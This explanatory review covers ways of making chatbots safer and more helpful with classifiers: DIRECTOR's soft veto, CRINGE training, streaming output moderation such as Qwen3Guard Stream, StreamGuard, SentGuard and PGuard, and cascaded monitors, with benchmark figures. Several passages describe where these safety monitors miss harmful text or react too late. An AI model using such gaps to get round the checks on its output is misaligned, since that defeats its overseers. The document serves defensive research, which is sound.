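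Beam blocking needs no training, but a classifier can still be useful because beam blocking catches only exact repeats. In one case, GPT-2 wrote the same sentence twice about where a Star Wars event would take place. With beam blocking, it wrote the sentence once and then said the same thing in slightly different words. DIRECTOR wrote about a new television series instead.

Another example shows the danger of penalising only one fault. Given a headline about a Canadian woman who survived three days stranded in a car, GPT-2 repeated the headline over and over, while DIRECTOR wrote a fluent news report in which the woman had died. The classifier had learned to penalise repetition, but its labels did not distinguish true statements from false ones.

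Arora and colleagues tested toxicity, contradiction and repetition in separate models and left combining them to future work. One could add a classifier head for each fault and multiply all the scores, but a response would then have to satisfy every classifier at once, and each new fault would need its own labelled examples. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) describes a model with seven outputs, including insults, threats and sexually explicit text, but only the one for general toxicity guides the decoding.

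### Does it work on larger models, and are the replies any good?

Arora and colleagues repeated the safety experiment with a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot, keeping the same settings. The original model scored 56.1%, the best of the other methods scored 71.4%, and DIRECTOR scored 86.2%. The larger chatbot was no safer than the small one to begin with, and DIRECTOR improved it by the same 30 points.

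They also noticed that DIRECTOR's replies could be generic or unrelated to the user's comment. Many were apologies, such as "I'm sorry. I didn't mean to hurt your feelings." Apologizing may be a good way to answer an insult, as they suggest, but a chatbot that always answers this way would soon become tiresome.

Other researchers have since measured DIRECTOR's drawbacks. *Click* (Zheng, Ke and colleagues, 2023) tested several methods, including DIRECTOR, on a small BlenderBot, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot. The researchers generated 25 responses to each conversation and measured how often at least one was toxic. To measure variety, they counted the different two-word sequences in the responses and divided by the length of the text. They used a larger chatbot to calculate the responses' perplexity, where lower is better.

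| Method | At least one toxic response in 25 | Variety | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on non-toxic text | 45.0% | 0.40 | 5.23 |
| DExperts | 30.3% | 0.40 | 8.92 |
| GeDi | 18.7% | 0.14 | 7.10 |
| DIRECTOR | 16.4% | 0.26 | 7.93 |
| CLICK | 8.4% | 0.49 | 6.48 |

DIRECTOR reduced toxicity by almost two thirds, but it made the responses about a third less varied. Zheng and colleagues' method, CLICK, trains the language model to give toxic responses a lower probability than similar harmless ones, and it did better on all three measures. The same classifier labelled CLICK's training examples and scored the results, which probably helped CLICK.

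People who compared single responses from CLICK and DIRECTOR found the two about equally fluent and relevant. Low variety is hard to notice in a single response, but it becomes noticeable when a chatbot gives nearly the same answer every time.

In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) tested DIRECTOR on OPT-6.7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. They compared it with a method that needs no training. For each new message, this method finds ten similar conversations with safe replies and adds them to the model's input as examples to follow. The table gives percentages for replies to messages that tend to provoke unsafe responses.

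| Measure | OPT-6.7B | With DIRECTOR | With ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to a dialogue-safety classifier | 57.8 | 79.8 | 77.6 |
| Safe, according to Perspective API | 74.4 | 97.5 | 89.3 |
| Safe, according to Hugging Face's toxicity classifier | 76.9 | 85.3 | 86.1 |
| Safe, according to a classifier trained on ToxiGen | 61.0 | 65.5 | 69.2 |
| Relevant to the conversation | 88.0 | 72.0 | 87.0 |
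| Preferred by a language model | 42.9 | 43.0 | 69.1 |

How much DIRECTOR helped depends on which classifier is used to measure toxicity. The improvement was 22 points with the dialogue-safety classifier, whose three training datasets included two that Meade and colleagues also used to train DIRECTOR. It was less than five points with the last safety classifier, which was trained on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech that is often indirect. DIRECTOR seems to have learned to avoid the kinds of toxicity in its training data much better than other kinds.

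The relevance score, another model's estimate of whether a reply fits the conversation, fell by 16 points. In one example, a user claims that Chinese people will cheat at anything, and DIRECTOR replies "Your opinion is quite wrong." The reply is safe and correct, but it gives the user nothing to think about. Meade and colleagues describe DIRECTOR's responses as harmless but not very engaging. The last row of the table is weaker evidence for this, because language models aren't always reliable judges and DIRECTOR did no worse there than plain OPT.

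### How much of the improvement comes from the veto?

DIRECTOR could make a chatbot safer in two ways. During training, examples of bad text change the shared layers. During decoding, DIRECTOR lowers the probability of tokens that the classifier scores as bad. The frozen model isolates the effect of decoding, because its language model never learns from the bad examples. It raised the share of safe responses from 60.7% to 77.5%.

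An experiment by Adolphs and colleagues, a team at Meta that included three of DIRECTOR's four authors, comes close to isolating the first. They built a version in which the classifier head has no lists of its own. It takes the language-model head's raw score for each token, z, and calculates

P_class = σ(a × z + b)

where σ is the sigmoid function, and a and b are the only two numbers added to the network. As long as a is positive, a token with a higher language-model probability always gets a higher classifier score too. At any one step, then, the classifier can't move a less likely word above a more likely one. It can only change the size of the gap between them, which may affect which complete response wins in beam search.

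This version still scored 94.4% for safety, compared with 95.2% for the full DIRECTOR and 59.4% for the original chatbot in the same tests. Since its classifier has almost no independent effect on word choice, most of its improvement probably comes from training on bad examples. On contradictions, it scored 92.5% and the full version 94.7%, so a separate head may help more there.

If training does most of the work, a second head may not be necessary. Adolphs and colleagues list the need to change the network's design as a drawback of DIRECTOR, because it makes the method harder to apply to existing models. Their alternative, the CRINGE loss, keeps a standard language model with one head. Whenever a token appears in a bad example, the method picks another token from the model's own top choices and trains the model to prefer it:

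L = log(1 + e^(z_bad − z_other))

The loss is small when the other token's raw score is well above the bad one's. After one round of training, CRINGE scored 94.5% for safety and 95.3% for avoiding contradictions, about the same as DIRECTOR. Repeating the training on the model's own responses, labelled by a classifier, raised these figures to 99.9% and 96.5%. The safety classifier that labelled those responses also scored the final test, so the 99.9% doesn't show that people would find nearly every response safe.

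Unlike methods that rely on training alone, DIRECTOR lets developers adjust the decoding parameter γ without retraining, just as they can adjust a filter's threshold.

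## How can a classifier stop a response midway?

Chatbots usually show a response while they are still generating it, so a check that waits for the last word may come after the user has read most of the text. Streaming moderation checks the response as it grows. The language model generates tokens as usual, a classifier scores each prefix, and the system stops or replaces the response if the score crosses a threshold.

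DIRECTOR's classifier influences which word comes next, but a streaming classifier doesn't. Suppose a chatbot replies to "I failed my driving test again" with "That is so stupid". DIRECTOR could have reweighted the tokens so that the chatbot wrote "annoying" instead. A streaming classifier can only detect "stupid" and end the response, which leaves the user without an answer unless another part of the system supplies one.

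A response that never crosses the threshold reaches the user exactly as the language model wrote it, so the classifier can't make ordinary replies duller. The classifier also needs less computation, because it scores only the token the language model chose rather than every candidate token.

The streaming classifiers described below score how harmful a text is, so a higher score is now worse. The system stops the response when the score rises above the threshold.

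### Checking every token

Qwen3Guard Stream is the streaming version of the Qwen Team's safety classifier. It is a separate language model that runs beside the chatbot and has two classification heads on its last layer. One head classifies the user's message so that the application can decide whether to continue the conversation. The other processes each token of the response as it arrives and outputs a probability for each of the labels "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe".

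The streaming version stores its earlier calculations, so it processes each token only once. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares it with the ordinary version, which has to process the whole response so far after every 32 tokens. In total, the ordinary version processes 1,760 tokens for a 320-token response and 16,896 for a 1,024-token response.

Frequent checks also give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe response at each check, and its mistakes were independent, it would stop 15% of safe responses within 16 checks and 80% within 160. Real mistakes aren't independent, because neighbouring prefixes are almost identical, but the risk still grows with the number of checks. Qwen3Guard Stream therefore flags a response only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. This filters out errors that last one token,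 but not longer ones.

The Qwen Team tested the largest streaming version on seven collections of English responses. Its average F1 was 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads finished responses. The middle-sized streaming version scored slightly higher than the largest, at 81.8. These averages all use the better of the strict-mode and loose-mode scores for each collection, so they somewhat overstate performance.

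To measure how promptly the classifier flags a response, annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 responses. The classifier's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of the responses. The researchers used sentences because people often disagree about the exact token at which a text becomes unsafe.

Detecting unsafe content midway through a response is harder when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen3Guard Stream detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only 66.8% of 569 such responses. The Qwen Team attributes this to the informal, loosely organised style of the reasoning.

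### Already unsafe, or about to be?

To train a streaming classifier, developers have to decide how to label an unfinished response. Qwen3Guard Stream learns to find the point where a response becomes unsafe. StreamGuard, the classifier presented in *Predict, Don't React*, learns to predict whether the response is likely to end up unsafe.

Both methods start by having other language models continue a prefix in several ways. For Qwen3Guard Stream, a classifier then judges the completed texts. If at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial, a large language model checks whether the prefix is unsafe on its own. The first token to meet both conditions and all later tokens receive the label of the full response, and earlier tokens are labeled safe.

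StreamGuard leaves out the second condition. Its target for a prefix s is the average harm score of M possible continuations:

target(s) = (1/M) × [h(s + continuation 1) + … + h(s + continuation M)]

Here h is a classifier's score for a completed response, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The main version uses M = 16, with four continuations from each of four language models. At the last token, the response is complete, so the target is the response's own label.

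Suppose the response to the failed driving test begins "Some people are simply too". In 14 of the 16 continuations, the next words are an insult, such as "stupid to drive", and in the other two they are harmless, such as "nervous on the day". The share of bad continuations is 87.5%, enough to meet Qwen's first condition. But the prefix itself contains nothing unkind, so the language model that judges it would call it safe. Qwen's method would therefore label the prefix safe, while StreamGuard's target for it is 0.875.

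With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier that had learned StreamGuard's target perfectly would stop the response before the insult, while one that had learned Qwen's labels would stop it only when "stupid" appeared. The drawback of forecasting is that it also stops responses that would have continued with "nervous on the day".

FUDGE also learns to predict how a text will end, but from only one ending per training example. Sampling 16 endings gives a less variable training target, but that target depends on how the four models that wrote the endings tend to finish a response. The chatbot that the classifier checks may finish its responses differently.

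The next table compares the two classifiers at their largest size, with Qwen3Guard Stream in strict mode. The comparison uses the 813 unsafe responses from the Qwen Team's test. A flag is on time if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence. The last column shows how often each classifier flagged safe responses from XSTest, a collection in which harmless text resembles harmful text.

| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed | Safe responses flagged |
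|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, trained on the worst continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, trained on the best continuation | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

In the bottom two rows, the training target is the highest or lowest harm score among the continuations instead of the average. A classifier trained on the highest score stops responses sooner but also flags more safe ones. Developers can therefore adjust how readily a classifier stops responses by changing its training target as well as its threshold.

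StreamGuard's advantage over Qwen3Guard Stream is small and may not come from forecasting alone, since the two classifiers started from different language models and were trained on different data. The test is also a weak measure of performance on responses that turn unsafe late, where forecasting should help most, because in 91% of the examples the first sentence is already unsafe. A flag on the opening words also counts as on time, even when there was little evidence for it.

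Forecasting also lets developers reuse StreamGuard's training targets for a classifier based on another model, because the targets are attached to pieces of text. Qwen's boundary is harder to reuse because it is a particular token, and language models divide text into tokens differently. A 1-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard based on Google's Gemma 3 learned from targets made for a different model and missed only 3.5% of the unsafe responses.

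*Predict, Don't React* timed streaming classifiers at between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The slowest took 97% as long as an 8-billion-parameter language model takes to write one token, so it could only just keep up. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it would take less than a tenth of the time the model needs to write each token.

### Waiting for the end of a sentence

A single new token often gives a classifier very little information. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a classifier that waits for a complete sentence, or a shorter piece of text ending in punctuation, before making a decision.

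SentGuard keeps each sentence in a buffer until the classifier approves it. While the user reads the first sentence, the classifier can examine the second and the language model can write the third. If a sentence fails, the system can stop the response before the user sees that sentence. Qwen3Guard Stream has no buffer, so an application that displays each token immediately may show the user an insult just before the classifier flags it.

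The buffer adds little delay as long as checking one sentence takes less time than generating the next. Yu and colleagues simulated this with responses that averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the language model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. When each check ran while the model generated the next piece, only the final check added time, so the delay was 36 milliseconds at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the model generated text slightly faster than the classifier could check it, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

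The user also waits longer for the response to begin. A model that writes 40 tokens per second takes 0.25 seconds to produce a ten-token sentence, and the check brings the wait to about 0.29 seconds. Without a buffer, the first token could appear after 0.025 seconds. Most people would hardly notice this delay in a written chat, but long sentences or a slow model would make it more noticeable.

Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on StreamSafe, a dataset of 62,000 complete and partial conversations. For unsafe responses, they took more of the partial examples from around the sentence where the harm first appears. On WildGuardTest, a collection of prompts and responses for testing safety classifiers, a version trained only on complete responses caught 61.3% of unsafe responses within two sentences. Adding partial responses to the training data raised this to 88.7%.

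The researchers compared SentGuard with other classifiers on five collections. The table gives averages calculated from their results, with and without StreamSafe's test set, where SentGuard had an advantage.

| Classifier | Caught within two sentences | Safe responses flagged | Caught, without StreamSafe | Safe responses flagged, without StreamSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% | 90.7% | 8.1% |
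| Qwen3Guard Stream | 69.6% | 9.3% | 77.8% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3Guard for finished responses | 77.9% | 18.5% | 84.3% | 11.8% |

SentGuard keeps most of its lead on the other four collections, so the lead doesn't depend on StreamSafe's test set. The classifier for finished responses caught more unsafe responses than Qwen3Guard Stream, but it also flagged many more safe ones, including 45.4% of those in StreamSafe. It was trained to classify complete texts and often flagged partial ones wrongly.

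These figures count sentences from the start of the response, not from the point where it becomes harmful. If a response turns harmful in its fifth sentence, a classifier that flags it immediately still fails to catch it "within two sentences". A classifier can therefore do well by readily flagging opening sentences, so the comparison also needs the share of safe responses it flags. SentGuard still stops about one safe response in 14.

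When a classifier catches an unsafe response midway, it saves the computation needed to generate the rest. On average, SentGuard reached its decision after 5% to 27% of the response, depending on the collection, saving 64 to 451 tokens.

### Reading the chatbot's own calculations

Qwen3Guard Stream and SentGuard process text the chatbot has already processed. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG team, presents a classifier that avoids this duplication by using the chatbot's hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers produce as it writes.

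PGuard combines the hidden states from several layers, using layer weights that can change from token to token, and passes the result to a small classifier. One version classifies each token's combined state separately. Others keep a running summary of earlier tokens, which helps them recognise harm that builds up over a passage.

Unlike DIRECTOR, PGuard leaves the language model frozen, so the chatbot writes as it did before. DIRECTOR was less effective when its language model was frozen, but PGuard has more information than that version did because it reads several layers and can retain information from earlier tokens.

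To save computation, PGuard can compute a score only at every tenth token. The running summary still includes every token, so each score reflects the text in between, but the classifier may react up to nine tokens late.

The table compares two of the Qwen Team's classifiers with two versions of PGuard, each attached to a language model with 9 billion parameters. F1 is an average over eight collections of responses. "Risky-looking responses" are harmless ones from tests designed to provoke false positives, and "ordinary responses" come from two collections of everyday requests.

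| Classifier | F1 | Risky-looking responses flagged | Ordinary responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard, no memory | 79.5 | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| PGuard, with memory | 86.0 | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3Guard Stream | 83.0 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3Guard for finished responses | 86.6 | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Memory clearly helps PGuard, which then almost matches a classifier that reads finished responses. But PGuard flags harmless text more often than Qwen3Guard Stream does, and would stop about one in 40 responses to ordinary requests, compared with one in 97. The F1 scores alone would therefore make PGuard look better than it is.

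Its main attraction is that it adds little computation. When attached to a 122-billion-parameter language model, the version without memory and the default version with memory reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 0.82% to 2.26%. Running a second large model as the classifier could raise the total computation to as much as 2.7 times that of the chatbot alone, according to the same team's measurements.

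*PGuard* also reports that, of the unsafe responses it caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. This figure excludes the responses it missed and comes from scoring every token. A system that checks every tenth token could react later, since the first tenth of a 50-token response is only five tokens long.

PGuard works only where developers can read the language model's hidden states. A company that uses another company's chatbot through an online service usually receives only the text, so it would need a separate classifier. Developers must also choose the layers and retrain PGuard for each language model, while SentGuard and StreamGuard can run alongside any model that produces text.

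### Constitutional Classifiers and cascades

Streaming classifiers can also defend a chatbot against people who try to extract dangerous information. Sharma and colleagues introduced Constitutional Classifiers for this purpose in 2025. These classifiers can score a response while the chatbot is writing it. Ball and Haupt explain in *Don't Walk the Line* (2026) that training the classifiers starts from a "constitution" of explicit rules, which lets developers adapt them quickly to new threats.

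To cover a new danger, developers can add a written rule and have language models generate training examples of what it forbids and allows. The older method would require them to find or commission messages about the danger and pay people to label them.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a similar process. The Qwen Team divided its safety policy into narrow categories, collected a few requests for each, and had language models write more. Some examples are paired with similar wording, such as a question about how to make a bomb and one about how to make a cake, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. Chatbots trained to be safe rarely write harmful responses, so the team got those from models without safety training. Several language models then voted on the labels, and their verdicts matched a small set of human labels with an F1 above 90.

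Written rules don't specify how to label a prefix. According to *Predict, Don't React*, Constitutional Classifiers train on prefixes that carry the label of the finished response, much as FUDGE does. The classifiers therefore learn to predict harm as well as recognise it once it has appeared.

A powerful classifier that reads every conversation is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) use a cascade to reduce the cost. A first classifier examines every conversation, and only those that it can't classify confidently go to a second. If the first classifier costs c₁ per response, the second costs c₂, and a share f of responses goes to the second, the average cost is

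cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Suppose the first check adds 2% to the computation needed to write a response and the second adds 170%. If 5% of responses need the second check, the two checks add an average of 2% + 0.05 × 170%, or 10.5%. If only 0.2% need it, the average falls to about 2.3%.

The PGuard team tested its own cascade, in which PGuard read every response and a slower classifier that reasons about its decision reviewed the ones PGuard flagged. On Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests, PGuard flagged 0.215% of responses. The second classifier cleared most of them, so the system blocked only 0.056% of responses. Reviewing only flagged responses reduced the second classifier's work by about 99.8%. The saving would be smaller on more varied conversations, such as the real chatbot conversations in WildChat, where PGuard flagged about 5% of responses.

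The rule for sending a response to the second classifier also determines which mistakes the cascade can correct. Suppose PGuard's threshold is 0.5 and only the responses it flags go to the second classifier. If PGuard gives a harmful response a score of 0.45, the second classifier never receives it. This cascade can remove false positives, but it can't catch anything that PGuard missed. A cascade that sends every uncertain case to the second classifier, as Cunningham and colleagues' does, could send scores between 0.2 and 0.8 and so catch this response. It would still miss a harmful response that the first classifier scored at 0.05.

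### What does the user see?

When an output classifier flags a response, the system usually replaces it with a refusal. Ball and Haupt cite systems from NVIDIA and Microsoft as examples, along with Constitutional Classifiers. They also mention a 2026 Anthropic system that requests additional permissions instead.

How a refusal looks in a streamed response depends on how much of the text the user has already seen. Without a buffer, the user may see part of the answer before it stops, perhaps mid-sentence. The application can delete the visible text, but the user may already have read it. With a buffer, the user sees only the sentences that passed, followed by the developers' chosen message. In both cases, a false positive cuts off a harmless answer that was useful up to that point.

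A less abrupt option is to remove the unsafe part of a response and have the language model reconsider before it continues. A system called CARE does this, and the Qwen Team tested it with Qwen3Guard Stream, a 40-token buffer and up to five attempts. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with and without written reasoning. Other language models judged safety and quality, and both scores are out of 100.

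| Version | Safety, first judge | Safety, second judge | Quality | Extra tokens the user waits for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 47.5 | 64.7 | 50.0 | – |
| Answers directly, with CARE | 85.7 | 95.7 | 66.4 | 70 |
| Reasons first | 43.8 | 59.0 | 58.1 | – |
| Reasons first, with CARE | 72.0 | 88.9 | 67.8 | 101 |

The streaming classifier still only determines when to stop, but the second attempt can turn a bad response into a good one. At 40 tokens per second, the 70 extra tokens add an average of about 1.8 seconds. Both judges found large safety gains but differed on how many responses remained unsafe. For the version that reasons first, one judge rated 28% of the responses unsafe and the other 11%.

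## Can a classifier make a chatbot more helpful?

Deleting an unhelpful answer leaves the user with no answer, whereas a reply can be made less toxic just by removing an insult. Someone looking for a child-friendly resort in Nassau, for example, needs the names of some resorts. To test how much a classifier can help, Xu and colleagues used FITS, their collection of conversations in which people marked each reply as satisfactory or not and corrected the bad ones.

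### Marks and corrections

The experiment used two chatbots of about the same size that can both search the internet before they reply. BlenderBot 2 writes its reply directly from the search results. SeeKeR, another Meta chatbot, first writes out a relevant piece of information and then bases its reply on it.

Xu and colleagues used the satisfaction marks in several ways. For reranking, a 311-million-parameter classifier chose among several complete replies. For reward-based learning, the same classifier picked the best replies to the training conversations, and the chatbot then learned to imitate those replies. For DIRECTOR, they used the marks to train its classifier head.

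The corrections trained individual parts of the chatbot, called modules. For example, people's search queries became training examples for the module that writes queries. Crowdworkers then talked to each version, marked every reply and rated the whole conversation out of 5.

| Feedback used | BlenderBot 2, good replies | BlenderBot 2, rating | SeeKeR, good replies | SeeKeR, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
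| None | 33.2% | 3.09 | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| Marks, with reranking | 36.1% | 3.00 | 53.7% | 3.55 |
| Marks, with reward-based learning | 36.4% | 2.83 | – | – |
| Marks, with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 3.07 | 55.5% | 3.48 |
| Better replies written by people | 40.3% | 3.37 | 52.2% | 3.47 |
| Corrections to modules | 42.0% | 3.35 | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| Corrections to modules, and marks with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 3.38 | 59.1% | 3.73 |

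Every method that used the marks raised the share of good replies. DIRECTOR did better than reranking, presumably because it isn't limited to choosing among finished replies. But its lead was less than two points for both chatbots and could be due to chance, since the researchers tested each method for significance only against the original chatbot.

The corrections produced most of the improvement in the best result. They raised BlenderBot 2's share of good replies by 8.8 points, and DIRECTOR added another 5.0. For SeeKeR, the corrections raised the share by 7.4 points. DIRECTOR raised it by 6.2 points on its own, but added only 2.4 when combined with the corrections. The corrections would probably have improved many of the same SeeKeR replies that DIRECTOR did.

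With DIRECTOR and no corrections, people's ratings of the whole conversation fell slightly for both chatbots, even though more of the replies were good.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the classifier, however, because marking a reply takes one click, while correcting it takes much more work. Few members of the public would write a better search query for a chatbot after getting a bad reply.

### What a veto can't supply

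In BlenderBot 2, a separate model writes the search queries and the classifier acts only on the reply, so the classifier can't correct a bad search. Suppose a user asks for child-friendly resorts in Nassau and the chatbot searches for "Nassau hotels". The results list popular hotels, so nearly every reply the chatbot is likely to write recommends one of them. The classifier could give all of these replies a low score, but it could only steer the chatbot towards the least bad one.

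The kinds of error that people reported fit this explanation. The table gives the percentage of replies with each problem.

| Chatbot and problem | No feedback | DIRECTOR | Corrections to modules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2, search query | 12.1 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| BlenderBot 2, use of search results | 18.6 | 17.3 | 20.8 | 16.1 |
| BlenderBot 2, the reply itself | 18.1 | 16.9 | 14.4 | 14.3 |
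| SeeKeR, search query | 11.9 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| SeeKeR, use of search results | 12.5 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 10.2 |
| SeeKeR, the reply itself | 13.2 | 10.7 | 12.2 | 11.6 |

DIRECTOR hardly reduced the number of bad search queries, while corrections reduced it by more than a quarter. With SeeKeR, DIRECTOR worked best on problems in the reply itself, where it did better than the corrections. The published figures don't account for every bad reply. For the original BlenderBot 2, good replies and the three kinds of error add up to only 82%.

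Corrections also made BlenderBot 2 slightly worse at using search results. It has no separate step for picking out information, so the passages people chose could train it only indirectly. SeeKeR, which has such a step, improved.

The soft-veto formula shows why it is hard to add information with a classifier. Suppose the language model gives the name of the right resort a probability of 0.01%. Even if the classifier gives that name a perfect score of 1 and every alternative 0.3, the probability rises to only 0.03% at γ = 1 and about 4% at γ = 5. To score the name correctly, the classifier would also need training that linked the resort with children, which satisfaction ratings of other people's conversations are unlikely to provide.

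### Did BlenderBot 3 use DIRECTOR?

The released version did not use it, although in their announcement Shuster and colleagues describe "our approach" as using it. According to their technical report, the chatbot had learned from the module corrections in FITS instead.

The two statements are compatible if "our approach" means the research programme. According to the technical report, the team expected to apply all its findings from FITS in the next release, once it had enough data from the public. But anyone who read only the announcement would reasonably assume that the chatbot on Meta's website was running DIRECTOR.

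The announcement also says that DIRECTOR did better in tests than ordinary language modelling, reranking and reward-based learning. The FITS figures for good replies support this, though the margins are small. The announcement leaves out the comparison with module corrections, which did better than DIRECTOR alone and which BlenderBot 3 did use.

According to the announcement, people rated BlenderBot 3 overall 31% higher than BlenderBot 2 on conversational tasks, which closely matches the two models' FITS ratings of 4.08 and 3.09. DIRECTOR can't have contributed to this gain. BlenderBot 3 was about 58 times the size of BlenderBot 2, but size alone doesn't explain the gain. OPT-175B, the language model Meta built BlenderBot 3 from, gave good replies 43.0% of the time after seeing five examples of each step. BlenderBot 3, which was trained on FITS and many other dialogue datasets, gave good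 replies 64.8% of the time.

### Turning complaints into corrections

Users rated only 5–6% of BlenderBot 3's replies, and corrections are harder to get than ratings. But people often complain in the conversation itself, and a complaint may contain enough information to correct the reply. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes JUICER, a method for making these corrections automatically.

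To imitate a real deployment, the researchers kept all the complaints in the FITS training data but only 20% of the marks and corrections. They trained a classifier on the marks they kept and used it to label the replies that no longer had marks. For each bad reply, a second model used the conversation, the reply and the complaint to generate 60 possible corrections, and the classifier picked the best one. Finally, the researchers trained BlenderBot 2 on the good replies and the corrections.

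A complaint is more useful if it suggests a better reply. For example, a user might object to a sudden change of topic and suggest going back to fruit drinks, whereas "You are talking nonsense!" only identifies a bad reply. Shi and colleagues estimated which complaints were usable by comparing each one with the chatbot's next reply, assuming that a similar reply meant the chatbot had been able to act on the complaint. They kept about 62% of the cases.

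The original BlenderBot 2 gave good replies 33.2% of the time. Training on the few human corrections raised this to 39.4%, JUICER to 41.9%, and JUICER combined with DIRECTOR to 45.5%. The best version with access to all the human labels reached 47.0%, so the automatic labels and corrections made up for most of the missing human work.

The same study found a reason classifiers may be more useful in training than during a conversation. The classifier could tell good replies from bad ones with a balanced accuracy of about 75% when it was given the conversation and the reply, where guessing would give 50%. When it was also given the user's next message, accuracy rose to about 96%. A classifier that vetoes replies can't use that message because the user hasn't written it yet, but developers preparing training data can.

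The 96% accuracy depends on FITS requiring people to explain what was wrong after every bad reply. Members of the public don't always say why they are dissatisfied. On 923 replies from real conversations with BlenderBot 3, none of which the classifier had trained on, including the next message raised accuracy only from 56.6% to 59.7%.

### BlenderBot 3x: the classifier as teacher

When Meta updated its chatbot in 2023, the classifier's main role moved from decoding to training. For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements from crowdworkers, feedback from the public and existing safety data. On test examples where all three human judges agreed, the model predicted with 87.5% accuracy whether people would call a reply good.

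The reward model labelled replies that BlenderBot 3 had given to the public. The new chatbot learned from the good replies in the ordinary way, and from the bad ones through the CRINGE loss, which favours the model's other top choices over each bad token. Suppose that after "That is so", the raw score is 5.0 for "stupid" and 4.5 for "annoying". The loss is log(1 + e^0.5), or 0.97. If training lowers the score of "stupid" to 1.0, the loss falls to 0.03. Adolphs and colleagues combine the two kinds of training in one formula:

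L = L_LM + α × L_CRINGE

where α sets how much the bad examples count. Because nobody supplies the replacement for the bad token, the method works only if the model's other top choices are reasonable.

Xu and colleagues first tested several ways of using the data, all on the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. The table gives the percentage of replies that the reward model rated good. It also gives F1, which here measures word overlap with replies written by lab members, from 0 to 100.

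| Added to the training data | Rated good by the reward model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| All messages from users | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All replies from the chatbot | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Replies with a thumbs up or down | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Replies labelled by a reward model trained only on public feedback | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Only the good replies, according to the full reward model | 90.3% | 16.6 |
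| Good and bad replies, according to the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round of training | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Imitating users made the chatbot worse, probably because many of them were hostile. The thumbs up and down ratings helped little by themselves because users rated so few replies, but a reward model trained on those ratings could label the rest. For the second round, the improved chatbot wrote new replies, and the reward model labelled those too.

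Adding the bad examples to the good ones raised the reward model's rating by only 0.1 points but improved F1 from 16.6 to 17.5. The F1 figures are more reliable here, because the reward model that scored the results was also used to select the training examples in the last three rows.

Xu and colleagues then trained the full model, with 175 billion parameters, for three rounds. Crowdworkers judged the replies to a sample of 213 real conversations:

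| Version | Good replies |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% |
| BlenderBot 3x, one round | 88.7% |
| BlenderBot 3x, two rounds | 90.9% |
| BlenderBot 3x, three rounds | 94.4% |

The share of bad replies fell from 14.7% to 5.6%. The reward model wasn't responsible for the whole drop, because after the first round the researchers noticed that it was missing some bad replies and added hand-written rules for repeated phrases and poor punctuation. They also chose only conversations that had been safe so far, which are easier to answer well. The percentages can't be compared with those from FITS, where people had a task to complete. BlenderBot 3 scored 85.3% in this evaluation and 64.8% on FITS.

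Members of the public also rated the new version higher. In 957 conversations, they gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% for BlenderBot 3, and a thumbs down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. They flagged slightly more of its replies as nonsensical or repetitive, but very few replies were flagged this way.

Training on bad examples had a weakness similar to a veto's. When the researchers added unsafe replies to the small model's training as bad examples, the model often produced incoherent messages, and its rating from the reward model fell from 90.4% to 71.3%. They suggest that the CRINGE loss had taught the model what not to say about sensitive subjects without giving it enough examples of what to say instead.

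Adding a single polite change of subject as a good example made the model safe, but it changed the subject far too often, and its rating fell to 39.7%. The best balance came from varying the wording to mention the topic and training the model not to change the subject in safe conversations. This brought the rating back to 90.4%, and a safety classifier passed at least 99.6% of replies even in the most hostile conversations.

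### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), many developers use a reward model in the same role. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Adolphs and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that the text stays sensible. The training then tries to maximise

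average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible result has a simple form:

P_new(y) = (1/Z) × P_LM(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

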